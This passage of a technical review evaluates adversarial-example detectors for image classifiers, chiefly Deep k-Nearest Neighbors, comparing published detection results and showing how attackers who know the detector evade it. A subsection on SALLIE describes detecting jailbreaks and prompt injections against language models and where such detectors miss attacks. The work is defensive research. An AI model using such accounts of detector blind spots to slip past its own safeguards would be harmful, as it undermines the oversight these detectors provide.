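| MNIST | Benign | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| MNIST | FGSM | 27.1 | 54.9 |
| MNIST | BIM | 0.7 | 16.8 |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 0.7 | 94.4 |
| SVHN | Benign | 90.6 | 90.9 |
| SVHN | FGSM | 9.3 | 28.6 |
| SVHN | BIM | 4.7 | 17.9 |
| SVHN | Carlini–Wagner | 4.7 | 80.5 |
| GTSRB | Benign | 93.4 | 93.6 |
| GTSRB | FGSM | 12.3 | 22.3 |
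| GTSRB | BIM | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| GTSRB | Carlini–Wagner | 3.0 | 74.5 |

Using the neighbours' votes changed accuracy on benign images by at most 0.3 points. On attacked images, the result depended mainly on the attack. The votes recovered the original class for most Carlini–Wagner images, but for fewer than one in five BIM images on every dataset.

The attack settings explain much of the difference. Papernot and McDaniel ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with a required lead of zero, so it could stop as soon as the wrong class had the highest score. BIM could keep raising the loss for 100 steps on MNIST and 20 steps on SVHN and GTSRB, changing each pixel by up to 0.25 on MNIST, 0.05 on SVHN and 0.1 on GTSRB. The 94.4% was therefore measured against the mildest form of the Carlini–Wagner attack. A larger required lead would probably have given the adversarial examples more neighbours from the wrong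 class.

Papernot and McDaniel acknowledge that the error rate on attacked images remains high, and rely on low credibility to identify the wrong answers. Credibility was below 0.5 for most attacked images of traffic signs, while the softmax value for the wrong class was often above 0.9 under FGSM and BIM. When credibility was high, the method often recovered the original class.

However, a credibility below 0.5 is weak evidence of an attack. If scores have no ties, the p-values of the correct class spread evenly between 0 and 1 on benign inputs, so about half of these inputs would have a p-value below 0.5 for that class. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives lower and upper bounds for this distribution. With 750 calibration scores, the chance of a p-value at or below 0.05 lies between 4.9% and 5%. Ties make low values rarer, and they are common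 on easy datasets, where many images have no neighbours from other classes. Even so, a threshold of 0.5 could reject a large share of benign inputs. The share of attacked images below a threshold such as 0.05 would be more useful, but Papernot and McDaniel present these results as diagrams of accuracy against credibility, without detection rates at a fixed false alarm rate.

The same property complicates their claim that credibility is better calibrated than the softmax output. On benign images, the softmax output matched accuracy more closely. They point out that the softmax output was almost always above 0.8, whereas credibility values were spread over more of the range. But a p-value is not meant to match accuracy. If a network is right 99% of the time and there are no ties, about 30% of benign images will have a p-value below 0.3 for their correct class, and the network will classify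 nearly all of those images correctly.

The results on images from outside the training classes are easier to interpret. Papernot and McDaniel tested the digit classifiers on images from other datasets and on digits rotated by 45 degrees, and averaged the scores.

| Classifier | Images | Average credibility | Average softmax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | 9% | 31% |
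| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | Rotated house numbers | 18% | 33% |

The correct class's p-value should average at least about 50% on ordinary benign inputs, so these figures are clearly low. The letters' average credibility was 6%, so at most 12% of them can have had a credibility of 50% or more. A rotated house number is still a benign input, but it is not exchangeable with the calibration images, so the limit on false alarms does not cover it.

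Papernot and McDaniel also searched the MNIST and SVHN test sets for images that the method classified with high credibility but differently from the official label. The examples they show were mislabelled or ambiguous, such as a 4 labelled 9 and house numbers with two digits in view. They found no mislabelled images in GTSRB.

### Judging each layer by the predicted class

Adding up the votes discards the information about which layer each vote came from. In the example with four layers, the attacked class received 2, 10, 40 and 74 votes. For a difficult benign image, the correct class might receive 20, 25, 36 and 45 votes. Both totals are 126, so both inputs have a nonconformity of 174 and the same p-value. Yet two votes in the first layer may be very rare for a benign input, while 20 may be ordinary.

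The framework of Raghuram and colleagues keeps the layers apart until the end, and compares each input only with benign inputs that received the same prediction. It has four stages:

1. In each layer, a test statistic measures how unusual the representation is for the predicted class. The framework allows any statistic, and Raghuram and colleagues use the neighbour-vote divergence $T$ described earlier.
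2. A p-value for each layer gives the share of benign inputs with the same prediction whose statistic is at least as large.
3. A combination rule merges the p-values of all layers into one number.
4. A final score compares this number with the best result for any other class, and the detector flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold.

Raghuram and colleagues show that Deep k-Nearest Neighbors fits their framework. If all classes except the predicted one are treated as one group, $T$ depends only on how many neighbours share the predicted label and how many do not. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors adds up these counts over the layers, whereas their framework first measures how rare each count is.

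For the third stage, their main choice is Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values:

$$\log q = \sum_{\lambda} \log q_\lambda$$

Here $q_\lambda$ is the p-value from layer $\lambda$. A very small p-value lowers the sum a lot, and several moderately small ones can do the same. If the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed on benign inputs, $-2 \log q$ follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom per layer.

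For the final score, the detector repeats the first three stages for each other class $c$, this time comparing the input with benign images whose correct class is $c$. If $\hat{c}$ is the predicted class, the score is

$$S = \max_{c \neq \hat{c}} \log q(\text{original class } c) - \log q(\text{predicted class } \hat{c})$$

The table gives invented p-values for an attacked and a benign input.

| Input and class | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Sum of logarithms |
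|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, predicted class | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.80 | −9.3 |
| Attacked, best other class | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.02 | −6.7 |
| Benign, predicted class | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | −2.5 |
| Benign, best other class | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 | −16.8 |

The attacked input scores about 2.5 and the benign one about −14.3. The attacked input stands out even though its last two layers look normal for the predicted class. Raghuram and colleagues expect a benign input that the network misclassifies to score in between, because it resembles both its correct class and the predicted one.

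Fisher's method assumes independent p-values, but each layer computes its representation from the one before, so the layers' p-values are dependent. Raghuram and colleagues recognise this weakness, but it matters less because they propose setting the threshold from the final scores of benign inputs rather than from the chi-square distribution. The dependence can still make the rule less efficient, for instance if the rule counts nearly the same evidence twice.

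The assumption would matter more to an operator who combined p-values from many inputs. A statistical version of Carrara and colleagues' proposal to judge each source by its average score might do this. The p-values of different inputs depend on each other if they share a calibration set. Bates and colleagues proved that with three times as many test inputs as calibration examples, and large numbers of both, a Fisher test with a nominal error rate of 5% gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time. They show that adjusting the test's critical value corrects this.

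### How much the extra layers add

Raghuram and colleagues tested the framework on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. They used the raw pixels as an additional layer, which gave six layers for SVHN and eight for CIFAR-10. They set $k$ to $n^{0.4}$, rounded up, where $n$ is the number of examples, so 8,000 examples would give $k = 37$. Fitting the detector requires no attacked images.

One experiment directly measures the benefit of combining layers. The attacks were PGD with a limit of 1/255 per pixel and Carlini–Wagner with a required lead of zero. The table gives average precision in per cent, which is the share of flagged inputs that are attacked, averaged over the possible thresholds. Average precision depends on how many attacked images the test set contains, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

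| Layers used | SVHN, PGD | SVHN, Carlini–Wagner | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | 63.5 | 91.4 | 74.0 | 96.6 |
| Last two | 64.4 | 92.1 | 74.1 | 96.9 |
| Last three | 68.5 | 93.9 | 74.7 | 96.6 |
| All | 73.8 | 96.3 | 77.1 | 96.6 |

The extra layers helped in three of the four cases, by 3 to 10 points. They made no difference against Carlini–Wagner on CIFAR-10. Raghuram and colleagues say this is because the attack is designed to work directly on the last layer's class scores. The zero lead probably matters too, since it can leave the votes split even in the last layer.

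Other refinements had smaller effects. Comparing the predicted class with the best other class, instead of testing the predicted class alone, raised average precision by 0.4 to 3 points. Adding p-values for every pair of layers did not help. Fisher's method did slightly better than two alternatives that do not assume independence: the harmonic mean of the p-values, and a measure of how unusual the statistics from all layers are when treated as a single list. Raghuram and colleagues suspect that the second alternative needs more benign examples per class than the 500 to 5,000 they had.

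Their tests compared the framework with five other detectors, including Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and the trust score. Two others were of the kinds that Craighero and colleagues later tested. One uses distances to class averages, the other uses estimates of local dimension, and both need attacked images for fitting. The fifth, Odds, adds noise to an input and measures how the class scores change. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors did well in some cases and poorly in others. The framework led most clearly in average precision on SVHN and CIFAR-10, but Odds and the trust score sometimes matched or beat it on MNIST.

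The ranking held up fairly well when the detectors that need attacked images were fitted on one attack and tested on another. When they were fitted on Carlini–Wagner and tested on PGD, the framework was best on SVHN and tied for first on CIFAR-10 with the detector based on class averages. With the attacks swapped, the framework was again best on SVHN but came second to Odds on CIFAR-10.

Part of the advantage over Deep k-Nearest Neighbors may come from how the representations were prepared rather than from the statistics. Raghuram and colleagues projected each layer's representation down to far fewer numbers before searching for neighbours, for example from 65,536 to 330 in the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network. The projection was designed to preserve neighbourhoods. They did not reduce the representations for Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, following the original paper. In the OverFeat test,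 such processing had mattered far more than the weighting of votes. Giving both methods the same reduced representations would show how much the separate p-values contribute.

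## How well the scores separate attacked from benign inputs

Published results for the same detector differ widely. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors has an AUC of 96.9% in one comparison and 61.5% in another. The two comparisons use different networks, layers, numbers of neighbours and attack strengths. The results below are for attacks that do not take the detector into account, which is the easiest case for the detectors.

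### A comparison of four detectors

Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019) report the more favourable result in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*. They trained ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and attacked it in six ways, two of which have not appeared earlier in this report. JSMA changes only a few pixels, but can change them a lot. EAD is a variant of Carlini–Wagner that also keeps the total size of the pixel changes small.

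Papernot and McDaniel had not turned their method into a formal attack detector, so Cohen and colleagues did. They took the method's p-values and trained a logistic regression on them, using equal numbers of benign and attacked images. A logistic regression multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight and converts the sum into a probability, in this case the probability of an attack. They compared this detector with three others, which also use a logistic regression trained on attacked images:

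- LID (local intrinsic dimensionality), which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates how many dimensions the data have around an input. The estimate depends on how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. If the data lie on a flat surface, doubling the distance gives four times as many neighbours, and if they fill a solid, eight times as many.
- The Mahalanobis detector, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class's representations and measures how far the input is from the nearest class mean. A deviation counts for more in directions in which benign representations vary little.
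- NNIF (nearest neighbour influence functions), Cohen and colleagues' own method, estimates how the loss on an input would change if a given training example had slightly more weight in training. It then checks how close the most helpful and most harmful examples are to the input in a hidden layer. For a benign input, the most helpful examples are usually among its near neighbours. For an attacked input, they are often far away.

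The table gives the AUC in per cent. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors uses only the embedding layer, while the other three use all layers.

| Dataset | Detector | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | PGD | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | 87.8 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 96.9 | 86.8 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 98.2 | 95.7 | 95.8 | 97.8 | 93.2 | 83.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 99.8 | 99.6 | 97.5 | 96.5 | 94.7 | 89.4 |
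| CIFAR-10 | NNIF | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.3 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | 93.7 | 83.5 | 76.7 | 93.8 | 73.8 | 78.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | LID | 92.3 | 78.6 | 51.6 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 51.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 99.9 | 96.4 | 62.1 | 74.4 | 78.5 | 62.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | NNIF | 100.0 | 97.5 | 77.2 | 96.5 | 96.6 | 74.9 |
| SVHN | Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | 85.2 | 94.6 | 91.1 | 95.2 | 79.1 | 84.8 |
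| SVHN | LID | 99.9 | 97.1 | 93.9 | 95.8 | 80.1 | 87.9 |
| SVHN | Mahalanobis | 100.0 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 99.2 | 94.5 | 95.8 |
| SVHN | NNIF | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 99.6 | 96.2 | 97.4 |

NNIF is the best detector in most columns, and Deep k-Nearest Neighbors is the worst in every SVHN column. On CIFAR-100, however, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors beats LID on all six attacks, with a gap of under 0.1 points on PGD. LID may do worse on CIFAR-100 because it searched for neighbours in batches of only 100 images, about one per class.

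The comparison is fairer when every detector uses only the embedding layer. On CIFAR-100, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors then beats LID on all six attacks, Mahalanobis on five and NNIF on two. On CIFAR-10, it beats LID on three and Mahalanobis on none. The neighbour vote is therefore competitive when all detectors are limited to a single layer, and much of its deficit in the table comes from the extra layers that the other detectors could use.

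All these figures exclude images that the network misclassified before any attack, which made up 32% of the CIFAR-100 test set. A deployed detector would also have to process such images, and some would cause false alarms.

### Why the embedding layer worked best here

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors was designed to use every layer, but Cohen and colleagues call its results on all layers "very poor" and do not publish them. This seems to contradict the InceptionV3 sweep, in which a middle layer was best and the last was almost useless against the iterative attack. They do not explain the difference, but the detector's design may explain it.

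The regression appears to receive one p-value per class, but not the network's predicted class. It can learn to flag inputs for which no class is well supported, much like a threshold on credibility. Both can therefore miss an attacked image whose neighbours in a middle layer still support the original class. In the embedding layer, an attack that stops early leaves the image between two classes, so neither has full support and credibility falls.

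The choice of $k$ probably helped too. On CIFAR-10, the tuned values were between 4,800 and 5,000, about the number of training images in each class. With so many neighbours, an attacked image that has moved most of the way into a new class can still have a mixed vote, even if its ten nearest neighbours all agree.

The differences between attacks are consistent with this explanation. Among the attacks, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors did best against Carlini–Wagner on all three datasets, and that attack can stop as soon as the prediction changes. It did worst on CIFAR-100 and SVHN against PGD, which continues after the prediction changes.

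Combining layers with equal weight also includes votes from early layers, which carry little information about class. A single middle layer might therefore still have worked despite the poor result on all layers, particularly if the detector had tested the predicted class. Cohen and colleagues did not report trying this.

### Attacks that the detector has not seen

A defender rarely knows the attack in advance, so Cohen and colleagues also trained each detector on FGSM alone and tested it on the other five attacks. Using only the embedding layer, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors lost at most 2 points of AUC on CIFAR-10 and 5 on SVHN. On CIFAR-100 it lost 14 points on DeepFool and 16 on EAD, but less than 2 on the rest. The best $k$ was 490 for FGSM but only 20 for DeepFool and 10 for EAD, so a badly chosen $k$ may explain part of these losses.

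Using more layers made the other detectors worse at this test. Against DeepFool on CIFAR-10, NNIF had an AUC of 98.0% with the embedding layer and 79.8% with all layers, although using all layers gave near-perfect results on FGSM itself. A regression with more measurements can fit the details of one attack more closely, and those details may not occur in other attacks. When the other three detectors used all layers, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors had the highest AUC on three of the five unseen attacks on CIFAR-10.

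A later detector also performed worse on attacks it wasn't trained on. *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph* (Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector whose reference set contains both attacked and benign images. The detector retrieves an input's neighbours in the embedding layer, and then the neighbours of those neighbours. It links these images in a graph based on the distances between them, and a second network classifies the graph as benign or attacked. On CIFAR-10, the detector had an AUC of 91.4% on PGD and 84.0% on AutoAttack when it was trained on the attack used in the test, but only 63.1% and 58.5% when it was trained on Carlini–Wagner.

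### A harder benchmark

Abusnaina and colleagues also tested Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and got less favourable results. In 2025, Yun and colleagues used the same networks and settings and added newer detectors. The table gives their AUC figures in per cent. LID and the graph detector were trained on the same attack they were tested on.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | ImageNet, FGSM | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner |
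|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | 61.6 | 51.2 | 61.5 | 52.1 | 89.2 | 78.0 | 68.9 |
| LID | 73.6 | 68.0 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 99.2 | 98.1 | 58.8 |
| Latent Neighborhood Graph | 99.9 | 91.4 | 89.7 | 84.0 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 86.1 |
| BEYOND | 98.9 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 97.6 | 96.3 | 95.5 |
| Yun and colleagues | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.99 | 97.6 | 99.99 | 91.2 |

BEYOND compares an input with altered copies of itself, using a separate large network trained without labels. Neither BEYOND nor Yun and colleagues' detector needs attacked images for training or searches a reference set for neighbours. On this benchmark, both distinguish attacked from benign inputs far better than the neighbour vote does.

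The figures for Deep k-Nearest Neighbors differ from those of 2021 by only about 0.1 points, so they are probably not independent confirmation. They also come from an unfavourable set-up. Abusnaina and colleagues used the outputs of all blocks of a ResNet-110, which had already worked badly for Cohen and colleagues, and set $k$ to 200 on CIFAR-10. They chose the smallest changes that still fooled the classifier more than half the time, because small changes are harder to detect. The benchmark shows that the method can fail almost completely, but not how well a neighbour vote can do at its best.

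### A broader test with a vision transformer

Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, tested nine detectors on 54 combinations of dataset, network and attack. The datasets were CIFAR-10, photographs of 45 kinds of mammal, and six classes from ImageNet. The networks were ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which are convolutional and apply small filters across an image, and ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and relates them to one another. The attacks were PGD, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack, each with perturbation limits of 8 and 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

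They also tried to improve the representations before any detector used them. Their method, U-CAN, leaves the classifier unchanged and attaches a small extra network to each of several layers. Each network shortens the layer's representation, scales it to length 1, and learns to place it close to a centre for its class. Training uses only benign images and adds a margin to each image's angle from its own centre. With a margin of 30 degrees, for example, the loss treats an image 20 degrees from its centre as if it were 50 degrees away. Training therefore continues to tighten the classes even after the nearest centre is the correct one, which should make a small shift towards another class easier to notice.

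The table gives the average F1 in per cent, with separate averages for each network calculated from the individual results.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT-B-16 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | 78.8 | 79.2 | 88.3 | 82.1 |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors with U-CAN | 87.4 | 81.3 | 93.1 | 87.3 |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 88.1 | 80.0 | 66.8 | 78.3 |
| Deep Neural Rejection with U-CAN | 89.8 | 84.5 | 96.1 | 90.1 |
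| Autoencoder | 86.5 | 86.9 | 93.3 | 88.9 |
| Softmax threshold | 35.0 | 15.7 | 94.3 | 48.3 |

Deep Neural Rejection trains a classifier on each of several layers and another to combine their outputs, and rejects inputs on which the layers are inconsistent. The autoencoder detector trains a second network to reconstruct benign images, and flags an input if the reconstruction is poor or changes the prediction. The last detector flags inputs whose largest softmax value is low.

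The retrained representations raised the F1 of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors by 5.2 points, with the largest gain on ResNet-50. The best detector overall used the retrained representations but no neighbour vote.

Neighbour votes worked well on the vision transformer, where their average F1 was about nine points higher than on the two older networks. But the softmax threshold averaged 94.3% there, compared with 88.3% for neighbour votes, and beat Deep k-Nearest Neighbors in 16 of the 18 transformer cases. The softmax threshold is therefore the better first choice for defending such a network, at least against attacks that don't take the detector into account.

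The softmax threshold is not always this useful. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, tested it on CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. The AUC ranged from 58% to almost 100%, depending on the dataset, the attack and the version of CLIP.

### How to read an F1 score

An F1 of 82.1% is less impressive than it may seem. If half the test inputs are attacked, a detector that flags everything catches all attacks and is right about half of its alarms. With 100 attacked and 100 benign inputs, its F1 is

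$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 100}{2 \times 100 + 100 + 0} = 66.7\%$$

A detector is therefore useful on a balanced test only if it scores above 66.7%. Deep Neural Rejection scored between 66.4% and 69.0% in all 18 transformer cases, so it barely separated attacked inputs from benign ones there.

Very different detectors can also have the same F1. On a balanced test, a detector that catches 82.1% of attacks and wrongly flags 17.9% of benign inputs has an F1 of 82.1%. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 36% of benign inputs has almost the same F1, but its false alarms might make it unusable for an operator who would accept the first.

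Mizrahi and colleagues used the attacked images to choose the threshold with the highest F1 separately for each of the 54 combinations. A defender has to set one threshold before the attack arrives, so the published averages are probably better than the same detectors would achieve in use. This applies even to detectors that need no attacked images for training.

The averages for the softmax threshold have the opposite problem. Its F1 is 0% in several cases, although a threshold that flags every input would have given about 66.7%. Raising every result below 66.7% to that level would lift its overall average from 48.3% to 76.6% and reduce the lead of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors from 34 points to less than 6.

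### Other results from 2026

Neighbour searches can work much better on features other than ordinary representations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a k-nearest-neighbour detector that uses features meant to capture how a network arrives at its output. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the detector had an AUC of 98.2% on PGD, 97.2% on AutoAttack, 88.0% on FGSM and 88.8% on Square, an attack that needs only the network's outputs. The benchmark above used a different network, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the choice of features matters more than the search.

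In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that the original Mahalanobis detector assumes the same spread for every class and that a few contaminated examples can distort its estimates. They let the spread vary between classes and estimate it from the most tightly clustered part of the data.

A very high AUC in a small test can be misleading. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector that combined Mahalanobis distances from five layers. In a pilot with 100 images of each kind, its AUC was 100%, even under cross-validation, in which each part of the data in turn serves as the test set. On the real test set, the detector caught no attacks. The distributions fitted to the full data were much broader than those from the pilot, and the average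 distance had changed by a factor of 6.75. AUC depends only on the ranking of scores within one test set, so a high AUC doesn't show that a threshold or a set of weights will work on another.

### Neighbour votes in language models

Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, also applied neighbour votes to models that process language. They used the votes to detect jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to make a model produce harmful output, and prompt injections, which are unauthorised instructions hidden in its input. Most of these attacks are not adversarial examples in the sense used here, because they need not be slightly altered versions of benign inputs.

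SALLIE takes the representation at the last position of the prompt in each of several consecutive layers. In each layer, it finds the 3 to 11 nearest neighbours among about 65,000 reference prompts labelled benign or malicious. It averages the share of malicious neighbours across the layers and flags the prompt if the average reaches a threshold. The method detects resemblance to known attacks and does not check whether the neighbours disagree with the model's output.

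Azov and colleagues tested SALLIE on three small models that accept text and images. With settings chosen separately for each model, its F1 was 0.87 on Phi-3.5, 0.84 on Gemma-3 and 0.52 on SmolVLM2. GPT-4.1-Mini, a language model asked to judge the prompts directly, reached 0.93. The test set held about 1,550 malicious and 1,000 benign prompts, so flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of about 0.76. Azov and colleagues chose SALLIE's thresholds to keep false alarms on validation data at or below 0.1%, not to maximise F1.

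On text, the Phi-3.5 version wrongly flagged 0.5% of benign prompts but missed 39% of jailbreaks and 32% of prompt injections. On images, it detected all 646 attacks but wrongly flagged 11% of benign inputs, over 100 times the limit set during validation. Another neighbour-based method had a higher F1 (0.91) on the same model but wrongly flagged 32% of benign text prompts.

Detection depended heavily on the threshold and the source of the attacks. For images on Phi-3.5, one group of settings had an F1 of 0.50 with a threshold shared between models and 0.99 with one chosen for that model. The Gemma-3 version detected almost all the attacks from one collection of image-based prompt injections but missed all 140 from another, a failure that an average over collections would hide.

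In language models, jailbreak prompts tend to lie closer to malicious prompts in the early layers and move towards benign ones in the later layers, according to *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026). This resembles the way an attacked image moves from its original class to the class the attack produces, with malicious and benign prompts as the two classes.

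### False alarms when attacks are rare

Most of these tests contain roughly as many attacked inputs as benign ones, while a real system may receive very few attacks. Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are attacked, $t$ the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1 - \pi) f}$$

Suppose one input in 1,000 is attacked, and a detector correctly classifies 85% of attacked inputs and 85% of benign ones, as in the best OverFeat result. Among 1,000 inputs, it would raise on average 0.85 correct alarms and 149.85 false ones, so about one alarm in 177 would be correct. With SALLIE's error rates for text on Phi-3.5, about one alarm in nine would be correct, because its much lower false positive rate more than makes up for the attacks it misses.

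A detector that catches 85% of attacks would need a false positive rate of about 0.085% for half its alarms to be real. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors could not reliably operate at that rate with the 750 calibration images that Papernot and McDaniel used, because its smallest possible p-value, with the correction that an exact guarantee requires, would be 1/751, or 0.13%. Setting a threshold of 0.085% would require at least 1,176 calibration images, and verifying the false positive rate would require far more.

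AUC averages the share of attacks caught over all false positive rates, including many that no operator would accept, so it does not measure how well the scores separate attacked from benign inputs in practical use. The share caught at a false positive rate of 1% or 0.1% would be more useful, but most comparisons of neighbour votes do not report it.

### Memory and running time

A neighbour-based detector has to store the representations of its reference set. DenseNet-121, the network in the ImageNet benchmark, has an embedding layer of 1,024 numbers. Storing these for the 1.28 million ImageNet training images, at four bytes per number, takes

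$$1{,}280{,}000 \times 1{,}024 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 5.2 \text{ GB}$$

Keeping only 256 numbers per image, as Carrara and colleagues did, reduces this to 1.3 GB. Early layers can be much larger. The first layer of Raghuram and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network produces 65,536 numbers per image, so storing its output for the 50,000 training images would take 13 GB. The 330 numbers per image that they kept take 66 MB. By comparison, Yun and colleagues' detector adds 2.6 million parameters to the CIFAR-10 network, or about 10 MB at the same precision.

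Running time depends on the hardware and on how many layers the detector searches. Mizrahi and colleagues ran every detector on a single processor thread in batches of eight images. On average, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors took 1.46 seconds, or 1.08 seconds with the shorter U-CAN representations, and the softmax threshold took 0.70 seconds. The U-CAN networks make up about 1% of the parameters for VGG-16 and the vision transformer, but 25% for ResNet-50.

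On a graphics processor, the search can add almost no time. Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured 6.01 milliseconds per image on CIFAR-10 for a detector based on neighbour distances in CLIP's image representation, compared with 5.88 for the softmax threshold. More elaborate methods are slower. Abusnaina and colleagues report about 1.5 seconds per image for their graph detector. NNIF estimates the influence of every training example on every new input, which was so slow that Cohen and colleagues used only 10,000 of the 49,000 training images when testing it.

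Each time the operator replaces the network, they also have to run the whole reference set through the new one and recalibrate the detector, because the new network produces different representations. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) try to avoid part of this work for a detector that uses a graph of layers instead of neighbours. They keep the main part of the detector and train only an adapter for the new network. Overall, this gave a higher AUC than training a detector from scratch, but training from scratch remained competitive when very little data was available.

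## Results when the attacker knows about the detector

The detection rates in the previous section come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. Attackers who know about it do much better, and researchers found larger weaknesses in neighbour votes as they improved their tests.

### Why knowledge matters

An attack that ignores the detector targets only the network's output, so it can leave the representations in some layers close to those of the original class. But the output and the hidden representations are both computed from the same input, so the neighbour votes need not disagree with a wrong output. They agree with it on most of a network's ordinary mistakes, which shows that some inputs mislead both. An attacker who knows about the detector needs such an input to lie close enough to a given benign image.

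Other kinds of detector often fail when the attacker knows about them. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they studied by designing attacks that took each detector into account. Five of the ten did not make the network any more robust, three made it slightly more robust, and two helped only on simple datasets. None of the ten counted neighbours' votes, although several examined hidden layers.

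Carlini and Wagner also found that the most obvious way to test a detector often made it look much more robust than it was. This is a particular risk with neighbour votes, because most attacks follow gradual changes in a score, while a vote changes in jumps. A small change to an image usually leaves its list of neighbours the same. An attack can therefore miss a small change that would have fooled the detector.

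### The first test of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel tested their own method against an attacker who knew the defender's training data. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on SVHN. The attack stopped the method from giving the original class on 19.6% of the MNIST images and 70.0% of the SVHN images. Papernot and McDaniel do not report how many of these wrong answers had low credibility.

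They reply that the successful attacks had changed what the images meant. In their examples, the altered digit is either ambiguous or now looks like the digit the method predicted. If a 4 now looks like a 9 to a person, "9" is a reasonable answer. They conclude that a limit on pixel changes is a poor definition of a harmless change, and that researchers need a definition closer to human perception.

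The reply is reasonable for the images they show, but they did not measure how people classified the altered images. It also applies only to the changes this attack found. A better attack might mislead the method and leave the digit recognisable.

### Full-knowledge tests on digits

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, gave the attacker full knowledge: the training images, the network's parameters, the number of neighbours, the distance measure and the calibration set. They rebuilt the method for MNIST with the original settings and used 9,250 test images for the attacks. For comparison, they repeated Papernot and McDaniel's test.

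| Test | Limit on the change | Accuracy (%) | Average credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign images | None made | 98.8 | 0.66 |
| Papernot and McDaniel's test | $\ell_\infty$, 0.2 | 88.9 | 0.08 |
| Sitawarin and Wagner's test | $\ell_\infty$, 0.2 | 17.4 | 0.10 |
| Papernot and McDaniel's test | $\ell_2$, about 3.5 | 50.0 | 0.14 |
| Sitawarin and Wagner's test | $\ell_2$, about 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.38 |

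For the attacks, the credibility column covers only images that the method misclassified. With the same detector and limit of 0.2 per pixel, accuracy was 88.9% in the earlier test and 17.4% in the new one. At a limit of 0.3, accuracy in the new test fell to zero.

These results weaken the argument that successful attacks change an image's meaning. Sitawarin and Wagner agree that a few of their altered digits could pass for another digit, but they saw visible changes to the digits' shape mostly under the $\ell_2$ norm. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, the changes were usually spread over the whole image and left the digit's meaning intact. Changes of meaning therefore probably don't explain most of the fall to 17.4%, although Sitawarin and Wagner did not test human viewers either.

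The attacks left some traces in the hidden layers. Sitawarin and Wagner show an attacked image of a 6 that the method classified as a 5. Its nearest neighbours were still mostly 6s in the first layer, but almost all were 5s in the last. A detector that scores each layer separately, such as the one by Raghuram and colleagues, might detect the first layer's disagreement. But an attacker who knew about that detector could account for the first layer too, so this experiment does not show that separate layer scores would be safer.

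### The cost of a credibility threshold

Most of the successfully attacked digits had a credibility below 0.1, while about 55% of the benign ones were above 0.9. This suggests rejecting inputs below 0.1. With that threshold, accuracy on benign images fell to 91.2%, and the detector still passed 28% of the attacked images when each pixel could change by up to 0.2, and 43% when each could change by up to 0.3.

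The loss of accuracy on benign images is consistent with the p-value guarantee that a threshold of 0.1 rejects at most about 10% of benign inputs on average. Accuracy fell by 7.7 percentage points, so the threshold rejected 7.7% of the benign images even though the method had classified them correctly. The method had misclassified another 1.2%, so the threshold rejected at most 8.9% of the benign images in total.

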